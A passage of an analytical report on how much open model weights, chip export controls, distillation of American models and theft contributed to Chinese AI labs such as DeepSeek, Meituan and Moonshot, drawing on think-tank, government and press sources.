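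The worked examples did not teach R1 to reason. An early version trained on them scored 59.0% on AIME, far below R1-Zero, and the next version reached 74.0% after more reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek copied OpenAI's answers, as alleged, the copied reasoning would most naturally have entered through these examples. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the R1 paper for *Nature*, says he can't rule out copying entirely but thinks other labs' attempts to replicate the work show that pure reinforcement learning can reach very high performance.

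DeepSeek built R1 without a release of o1, but it used earlier Western papers and tools, so R1 isn't evidence that it could have managed without them. R1's training system used vLLM to generate the attempts. GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. The older algorithm needs a second model, usually about as large as the one in training, to estimate how well each attempt is going. GRPO compares attempts with one another instead, which saves a lot of memory for a lab short of chips.

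### The objection that o1 showed the way

OpenAI withheld its recipe for o1, but the release in September 2024 showed other labs that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked. According to a forum comment, *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3*, people had discussed the idea countless times in 2022 and 2023, but no company did it at a decent scale. One likely reason is that many other ideas sounded as promising, and most such ideas fail. After o1, labs knew which one to use their chips on.

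The cost of training R1 suggests how much that was worth. According to Scientific American, the training on top of V3 cost $294,000. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, this is 147,000 GPU-hours, or three days on V3's cluster. A lab could easily spare three days, but it would find it harder to try ten ideas of this kind on a model of V3's size, each with months of engineering behind it, to find the one that worked. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI o1* notes that OpenAI had released "a substantial amount of information" about the model, including a post on the training method.

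DeepSeek had already begun this work, however. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and used it to improve the mathematical reasoning of a model with 7 billion weights. In December, the V3 report described how DeepSeek had used models from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason. The company therefore had working versions about three months after the o1 announcement, which would be very fast for a team starting from nothing. The announcement probably persuaded DeepSeek to devote more chips to the work, but only people inside the company would know how much it changed their plans.

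Chinese labs may have needed American companies to go first and prove that a goal was reachable, but stopping open releases would not end that dependence. OpenAI announced o1 because it wanted to sell it, and would have done so even if Meta had never published Llama. Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025) quotes one interviewee who thought that if OpenAI had kept sharing its research after ChatGPT, the United States would be further along and China "just as far ahead". That is a guess, but R1 is consistent with it, since keeping o1's recipe secret gave OpenAI a lead of about four months.

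Other secrets might last longer than o1's. Ball thought all signs pointed to o1's breakthrough being relatively simple, and the method works best where a program can check the answer. Guo and colleagues wrote that they had no comparably reliable reward for tasks such as writing, and that they had not yet applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering because each test took too long to run. To match a closed model in those areas, a lab would have had to solve problems that R1's recipe did not solve.

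## How tightly chip limits bound Chinese labs

The argument that free model weights made up for scarce chips depends on how scarce chips were in China, which changed a lot between 2022 and 2026. The American rules hardly reduced China's supply in their first year. They became much stricter in October 2023, but Chinese companies got around them by renting chips abroad and buying smuggled ones.

### What Chinese companies could get

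A simple count of chips is misleading because some do many times the work of others. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts them all into H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. An H800 counts as one, an A100 as about a third and an H20 as 0.15. The estimates run to about the start of 2026, and the ranges are 90% confidence intervals:

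| Source | Period | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100s and a similar AMD chip | 2020 to October 2022 | 63,000 |
| A800s and H800s | October 2022 to October 2023 | 155,000 |
| H20s and a similar AMD chip | Late 2023 to April 2025 | 245,000 |
| Smuggled chips | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Chinese companies' own chips | Mostly since 2024 | 904,000 (560,000 to 1.1 million) |
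| Chips rented abroad | Latest estimate | 1,026,000 (600,000 to 1.8 million) |
| Total | | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) |

The first three rows are the most reliable, because the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. They add up to about 460,000, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models and got nearly the same total. The newsletter is still confident of the figure only to within a factor of ten.

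Before the controls, Chinese buyers legally bought about 198,000 A100s. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of them, or about 5%. The controls took longer to affect labs that had stocked up like this.

Nvidia got around the October 2022 rules with two similar chips, the H800 and A800. Chinese buyers acquired about two and a half times as much computing power in the year these chips were legal as in the two years before the controls. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but took a year to correct it. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 were less than 2% of the roughly 116,000 sold in China.

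The October 2023 rules limited arithmetic speed much more strictly, so Nvidia designed the H20, which RAND rates at 6.7 times slower than the H100. At that ratio, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to train V3 in the same two months. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s. The H20 has more memory than the standard H100 and, according to ChinaTalk, may be better for answering users' questions. The new rules therefore restricted training models more than running them.

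Legal purchases continued at about 160,000 H100 equivalents a year, roughly the same rate as under the earlier rules. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI (2026), so China's legal supply fell further behind every year.

### Smuggled, domestic and rented chips

Smuggling made up some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of its scale. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the total. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each one sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Near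 the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of the computing power inside China.

Customs records also suggest that chips were smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. It is less clear how useful the smuggled chips are for training large models, because they may be spread among many small buyers and Nvidia won't service them when they break.

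Huawei supplies most of the domestic computing power. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, with the combined computing power of about 700,000 H100s. According to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, American officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025.

Some of the difference may come from where Huawei got its parts. According to the committee, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million units of the 910B's main computing component for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that passed them to Huawei. That would be enough for every Ascend that ChinaTalk counts, even at two per chip. Many of China's "domestic" chips may therefore contain parts that Huawei could not have made in China in such numbers.

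Rented chips are the largest source and the least certain. Until November 2026, American rules controlled where a chip went but mostly not who used it over the internet. The committee says that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. If a B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, this arrangement is equivalent to about 90,000 H100s.

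ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can train large models on chips rented abroad, because of the distance. The objection is weak, since chips in a training cluster mainly exchange data with one another, not with engineers in China. The committee also cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips.

### The position in late 2026

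Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that American data centres have received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and Chinese ones about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk's figures give China a similar share of 9%, or about 14% (2.8 million of 20 million H100 equivalents) when chips rented abroad are included.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But that is still five times as many H100s as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A Chinese company with full use of the Horinger site could train a model as large as the frontier models of 2024, though probably not one as large as the biggest American models of 2026.

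China's own factories won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because China makes very little high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

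Beijing may have caused some of the 2026 shortage itself. In January, the US Commerce Department began to consider export licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its newest. The House committee reports that Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that more than 400,000 chips could follow. But Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) says that as of June the Chinese authorities had not let the country's AI companies buy the advanced chips Washington had approved. In August the market researcher TrendForce (2026) still considered H200 deliveries highly uncertain and expected domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. If Brookings is right, these companies were short of chips partly because their government wanted them to buy Chinese ones.

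The United States then moved to limit chip rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The cluster that trained V3 was almost three times as large.

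Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. It formally removes the January 2025 controls on the weights of closed models, which the government had already said it would not enforce.

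The rule followed an uproar over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. If enforced, the rule could cut off China's largest single source of computing power, but it came too late to affect any model discussed here.

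### Which models Chinese companies trained on Chinese chips

LongCat 2.0 is the only recent Chinese flagship model whose developer has publicly claimed, in detail, to have trained it entirely on domestic hardware. Meituan said it used more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was technically plausible.

The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses about 48 billion per token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. That comes to about 10²⁵ operations, three times V3's total and about a quarter of Llama 3.1 405B's. Meituan also disclosed that its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and points to the 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days, assuming the chips reached 30% of their peak speed, as Huawei reported for a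 smaller training run of its own.

Meituan's account is therefore believable, though the company hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how often the chips failed. In independent tests, LongCat performed at around the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. China can now complete a very large training run on its own chips, but LongCat doesn't match the best American or Chinese models.

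DeepSeek's V4 is a more ambiguous case. The company released a preview in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training. Cunningham points out that DeepSeek could have used them only for later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which chips mostly generate answers. There is no conclusive evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Huawei chips.

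An earlier attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips seems to have gone badly. In August 2025, three anonymous sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had delayed its planned R2 model after struggling to train it on them, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025). Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

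Chinese labs have good reason to prefer Nvidia. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs when answering users' questions, and of eight to ten in training, which depends more on raw arithmetic and constant communication between chips. Training a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, compared with about five days on as many GB300s. The Ascend estimate could be anywhere from 33 to 146 days, depending on how well the cluster runs, and Cunningham had to assume how much text Moonshot used because the company hasn't disclosed it. Epoch AI adds that the software for Chinese chips has many bugs and poor documentation, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

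### Evidence that the limits hurt

Liang offers the best testimony for the view that chip controls held Chinese labs back. In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he blamed the chip bans rather than a lack of money. He was not raising money at the time, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

Two years later, Liang made a stronger version of the claim to investors. Zhang (2026), *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports from minutes of the meeting that he attributed every difference between Chinese and American AI, including differences in talent, to computing power. According to the minutes, DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies but had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which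 had arrived in the previous two months.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the minutes are genuine. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that the company paused a fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks, which suggests that a real conversation leaked. But he had reason to tell investors that computing power was all DeepSeek lacked, since he was asking them for money to buy more.

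The figure of 20,000 chips also agrees with what DeepSeek has made public. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s are worth about 3,200 H100s. Adding V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s gives about 5,200, which is consistent with the company having fewer than 10,000 before the recent deliveries. The 20,000 figure is harder to reconcile with a 2024 guess by Dylan Patel, an analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If Patel was right, DeepSeek was much less short of chips than Liang suggested.

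The minutes also show that money had become a problem. Liang reportedly said that the largest models use about 800 billion weights per token, compared with tens of billions for China's most advanced models. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that size even if it spent the roughly $7 billion it had just raised entirely on computing power. Some of that cost reflects the difficulty of buying chips, but Liang also said that China invests less in AI than the United States does, so lifting the controls would not have given Chinese labs budgets as large as American ones.

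The House committee sees an even deeper dependence. It found that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without Western supply, and that it relies on imported chipmaking equipment, restricted chips that Chinese firms use through foreign data centres, imported memory, and abilities copied from American models. China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking tools and services in 2024.

The committee was arguing for stricter laws, and its evidence that China uses these supplies is stronger than its evidence that China could not do without them. LongCat, for example, seems to have needed no Nvidia chips, though its processors may contain parts made by TSMC or depend on imported equipment. The committee does not list open releases among the things China could not do without, so if its list is right, China needed other Western supplies more than it needed Llama.

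### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

Some people think the controls had the opposite of their intended effect. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared nine days after DeepSeek released R1 and argued that "scarcity fosters innovation". Companies with plenty of chips can improve their models by using more chips, so they have less reason to make the most of each one. DeepSeek's engineers couldn't do this, so they looked for more efficient ways to train. Brookings concluded that the controls might be speeding up China's progress.

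*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that better software allowed Chinese labs to get past limits on hardware. It uses the example of Tencent, the Chinese games and social media company, which published Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. This mixture-of-experts model beat Llama 3.1 on some tests. According to its documentation, Tencent trained the model on H20s, the slower chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China.

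Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of the hardware in Tencent's published code. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a way of sharing memory between chips that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. These features point to modern Nvidia data-centre chips, but only Tencent's own statement identifies them as H20s. Tencent had openly said it used the A100 for another of its models, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding its hardware.

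The paper understates how far the H20 falls short of the H100. It puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, whereas ChinaTalk and RAND put its arithmetic speed at about 15% of the H100's. The lower figure makes Tencent's achievement more impressive, but also probably more expensive. A company of Tencent's size could make up for slow chips by using many more of them, but a start-up could not.

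Tencent split the model across its chips with DeepSpeed, a free library from Microsoft, and used a 16-bit number format developed at Google. If software let Tencent overcome its chip shortage, some of that software was Western and public. *Whack-a-Chip* is therefore evidence that open code is useful, as well as evidence against the effectiveness of chip controls.

In February 2025, RAND made three points in response to the claim about efficiency. The first is that AI developers everywhere become more efficient. Over 12 years, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, for a total reduction of about 262,000-fold. American companies also work within fixed budgets and have made smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

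RAND also argues that a shortage of chips limits how many experiments a lab can run, and that if scarcity produced better innovation, start-ups with little computing power would be leading the field. Liang took a partly different view in 2024, saying that more investment doesn't necessarily produce more innovation, or the big firms would already have monopolised it. But he was comparing DeepSeek with richer Chinese companies, and nobody has claimed that DeepSeek would have done worse with more chips.

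RAND's third point is that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia sold before the controls covered them, so its success is little evidence about the effect of the stricter rules that followed. This was a fair objection in early 2025. It is somewhat weaker now because Meituan and Moonshot have produced strong models after more than two years of the stricter rules. But Chinese companies also used rented and smuggled chips in those years, which makes it harder to judge the rules' effect from these models.

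Scarcity probably changed what Chinese engineers worked on. DeepSeek's work on the H800's slow links, for example, only recovered speed that export controls had taken away. Other improvements, such as the compressed attention cache in DeepSeek's V2, would have helped any lab, and a lab with more chips could have used the same idea to train a larger model. So scarcity may explain why Chinese labs found some of these methods first, but efficient labs would almost certainly have done better with more chips.

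People who disagree about the chip controls describe their effect on Chinese models similarly. The House committee, which wants stricter controls, writes that the chip shortage has shaped China's progress on models without stopping it. Cunningham, who thinks China's own chips are nearly sufficient, reaches much the same conclusion.

### How much scarcity raised the value of free weights

The case that open weights were worth having is stronger for years when chips were scarcer. Black-market prices roughly measure that scarcity. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In the two cases where it lists both prices, buyers paid about 28% and 106% more. A lab that could buy at those prices would value a saved GPU-hour at up to about twice what an American lab would. That is much less than the fivefold increase in the earlier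 example of a lab that couldn't buy more chips at any price.

Not every company could buy chips on the black market. Liang reportedly told investors that the larger Chinese internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could get some chips in violation of American rules. Companies that can't risk buying smuggled chips have to rent chips abroad or use Huawei's Ascends. A small start-up may not be able to afford either, so free model weights are especially valuable to it.

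The timing doesn't fit the scarcity argument well. Chinese labs built on Llama's weights most in 2023, when they could legally buy H800s for most of the year. Chips were hard to get everywhere then, but many of those labs probably chose Llama because they lacked money, time or experience. The limits tightened in 2024 and 2025, when DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading labs were already pretraining their own models. A chip shortage would then have made efficient training methods and software more valuable to them than weights they weren't using.

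The case that open weights matter would be stronger if an American developer released a model that uses 800 billion weights per token, as Liang described. No Chinese lab seems to have the chips to train one, so the release would give Chinese labs a model they couldn't train themselves. But running it would take about ten times as much computing power per token as running China's best models.

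## Which other sources would have replaced a missing release

Free weights help a lab most when it has no other way to get a comparable model. If Meta had never published Llama, a Chinese lab could still have trained a model itself, downloaded one from another developer, trained one on the answers of a closed American model, or stolen one. If any of these would have given the lab what it needed within a few weeks, Llama made little difference, however many people downloaded it.

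### Training alone or starting from another open model

By late 2024 the strongest Chinese labs could replace Meta's weights with their own. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 57 days, and the result was at least as good as Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek published V3's weights, so other companies could use them too. V3 came out five months after Meta's model, so without Meta, a Chinese company that wanted open weights of that quality from any source would have waited about five months longer. This assumes that DeepSeek would have built and published V3 anyway, which seems likely, since it pretrained the model itself and used a design quite unlike Llama's.

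Llama was hardest to replace in 2023, when companies had far fewer alternatives. When Meta released the first LLaMA that February, GLM-130B was the main large Chinese model available for download. 01.AI's Yi followed in November, but it copied Llama's design, so without Llama it would probably have come later. EleutherAI and the French company Mistral also published models, which would still have been available if Meta alone had withheld its models, but not if all Western developers had.

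Chinese labs have since come to rely on one another's releases. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on the open Olmo models, made this point in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. He wrote that some Chinese labs with top-tier models had started building them only after DeepSeek, and that many companies needed just six months to come near the best open models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that DeepSeek had become the most followed organisation on the site, and that most of the site's popular papers came from Chinese organisations.

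AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a blunter account that people at Chinese labs gave in early 2026. They said that DeepSeek supplies a nearly frontier-level base model and that everyone else closes the remaining gap through post-training. One person described a belief inside their company that months of experiments could turn out worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. If so, a lab that starts from someone else's model may be able to pretrain its own but have decided that the effort isn't worth it.

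The newsletter's examples are less certain. Its sources claimed that Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek's V3 and that Z.ai built GLM-5 on V3.2, but the newsletter marks both claims as unverified. It also cites Nvidia's description of K2.5, according to which Moonshot continued pretraining its own K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens, as much text as DeepSeek used for all of V3. Moonshot may have borrowed DeepSeek's design or software, but it clearly did a lot of pretraining itself.

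### The case that closed models were the real source

Some American officials think Chinese labs learned mostly from closed models. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, one official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

There are good reasons for this view. Closed frontier models are ahead of open ones, so a lab can learn more from their answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when the company released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Published weights could not have kept a lab as up to date.

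The argument about scarce chips also applies here, because American chips produce the answers and the Chinese lab pays only for the query. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly. Lambert similarly argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a lab with more money than it can spend on chips can get more computing power by using another company's model.

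Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure gives the volumes for three companies. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a Washington think tank, adds the figure that Anthropic gave for Alibaba in June:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning in multi-step tasks, software engineering |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
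| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning, coding, data analysis, images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |

These counts are Anthropic's and cover only one American provider. Just Security reports that OpenAI has told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models. The publication concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

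Chinese researchers have also described the practice, so the evidence doesn't come only from rivals' accusations. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described a more systematic method. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it.

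In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used GPT-4o to write training material for a smaller model, in the form of plans for coordinating several AI programs on one coding problem. Meituan also says it trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, so a lab can train one model without American hardware and still use an American model's output to train another.

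The most sweeping statement came from three American agencies in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and say it considerably shortens development and cuts training costs. They also call DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

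### What the American evidence shows

The agencies give stronger evidence that distillation took place than that it improved the companies' models. They infer that distillation is the core of the strategy from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale reflects how much the companies wanted the answers and could be large even if the answers helped little. The advisory doesn't compare a model trained with the data to one trained without it.

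The section on DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly predate R1, which came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist by mid-2025. The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating V3 and released V3.1 and V3.2 under the same name. In that case, most of the list is irrelevant to the original R1 and V3, the models that made DeepSeek famous.

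Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. If Moonshot learned from that model, the government's best-known case against closed-model distillation also involves a Western open release.

Sources also disagree about whether Claude Fable 5 contributed to Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train K3. A month earlier, Lambert had written in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because they came out too soon after it. CyberScoop dates the White House's similar accusation against Moonshot to June, the month before K3's launch. The agencies may know things Lambert doesn't, but data collected that late could hardly have affected more than the last stages of training.

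Lambert also estimated how much data Anthropic's February figures represented. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he got 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. His own team used about 20 billion tokens of example answers for Olmo 3, so he thought the data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He called the effect on DeepSeek negligible.

That last judgement may be too quick, because on the same assumption DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion that Epoch AI thinks it takes to distil R1 into another model. However, DeepSeek used some of the exchanges to grade answers, so it got less training text from them. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that DeepSeek made far fewer queries than the others, yet its models are among the strongest in China. He thinks nobody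 knows how much distillation contributes to models near the frontier, and wants the US government's AI testing centre to study it.

Anthropic and the agencies also have reasons to emphasise the threat. Anthropic sells access to the models and has long supported export controls. It argues that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models and don't prove that the controls have failed. It adds that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. That is a reasonable point, because the lab still has to train a model on the answers. But Anthropic's counts alone don't show that the dependence is significant.

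### The Chinese reply and other explanations

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who answered the advisory by crediting self-reliance, also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (相, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use.

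Chinese officials were less absolute in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators, who defended it as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. The regulators made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Washington uses the issue to align Congress and the administration.

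The documents that Reuters collected show that Chinese developers distil American models, but the ministry is right that others distil models too. At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Nvidia distilled much of its latest Nemotron family from Chinese open models. If distillation proved that a lab couldn't manage alone, it would prove the same about American companies.

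Some analysts think Chinese labs distil because they lack data, not ability. Kevin Xu, the investor who writes the blog Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese labs before he wrote *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to hire experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Xu found no full-fledged industry of this kind in China, and one research team told his group that the Chinese data vendors it had tried were a waste of time. He argued that start-ups therefore turned to Claude, while labs inside large companies could use data from their own products. He expected a complete cutoff to be a temporary setback for some labs.

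A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, and convenience probably matters as well. Alibaba is one of the largest companies in China and has plenty of its own data, yet Anthropic attributes more than twice as many exchanges to it as to MiniMax, all within about six weeks.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American developer Zyphra, is sceptical for a similar reason. It argues that Western labs distil from human experts, that Chinese labs distil from Western labs because that is much cheaper, and that China has enough experts to supply the same material if it had to. This is plausible, but the industry that Xu failed to find would take time to build, and the dispute is about how much that delay would matter.

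Chinese labs may also buy human data second-hand. According to an off-the-record account in AI Proem, an American lab might pay about $10 million for a set of expert answers, with exclusive use for a month or two. Chinese labs could then allegedly buy part of the set for $1–2 million. The account is anecdotal, but it would explain how Chinese labs could trail by a few months without open weights or distillation.

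### Limits of distillation

Answers from a stronger model are most useful at the start of post-training. Reinforcement learning of the kind that produced R1 teaches a model nothing about a problem if all its attempts fail. Training on the stronger model's answers can get it to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 200 tries. With 16 attempts per problem, it has about an 8% chance of getting at least one right, so most of the chip time is wasted. If training on distilled examples raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to about 81%. A lab without such examples could instead do what the Zyphra researcher describes, which is to have the model make many more attempts, train it on the correct ones and repeat. With 200 attempts per problem, the original model would have a 63% chance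 of at least one success, but the lab would use more than 12 times as much computation. Labs can therefore manage without distillation, but it helps most when chips are scarce.

The main part of reinforcement learning can't use another model's attempts in the same way, because the training has to adjust what the model itself tends to write. Interconnects notes that generating the model's own attempts takes most of the computing in this stage. A lab has to do that work on its own chips. Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability. He still expects distillation to help a lab enter a new field, such as the advanced physics problems on which American models are far ahead.

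Even where distillation works, the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert reports that teams who publish their training data have had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. Some teachers make the student worse. Open models are easier to modify and study, so they may be more convenient teachers, in which case closed models are easier to replace than the advisory suggests.

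Distillation also requires a model to train. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team could use o1's answers only because Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-72B. Any lab without its own pretrained model would likewise need both open weights and a closed model's answers, so one could not replace the other. By 2024 the weights could come from China, but in early 2023 they would often have come from Meta.

People also disagree about how close a distilled model gets to its teacher. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House conceded that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on some tests. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the memorandum also warned that they cost a fraction as much. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that the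 concession is out of date, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* suggests that both could be right, because distillation can bring a model's test scores close to its teacher's without giving it the teacher's ability to recover from mistakes. The paper regards the question as open.

A student model that outperforms its teacher must have gained some of its ability from something other than distillation, so Lebovic's example, if it holds up, is evidence of Chinese engineering. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Xu suggested to Lambert that an American strategist might want to let some distillation continue, because labs that depend on it may never learn to lead.

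### Theft

Stealing the weights of a closed frontier model would provide more than any open release has. CyberScoop notes that American officials and business leaders have for decades accused China of industrial espionage through hacking and insiders. Model weights sometimes leak, as Mistral's Miqu-70B did.

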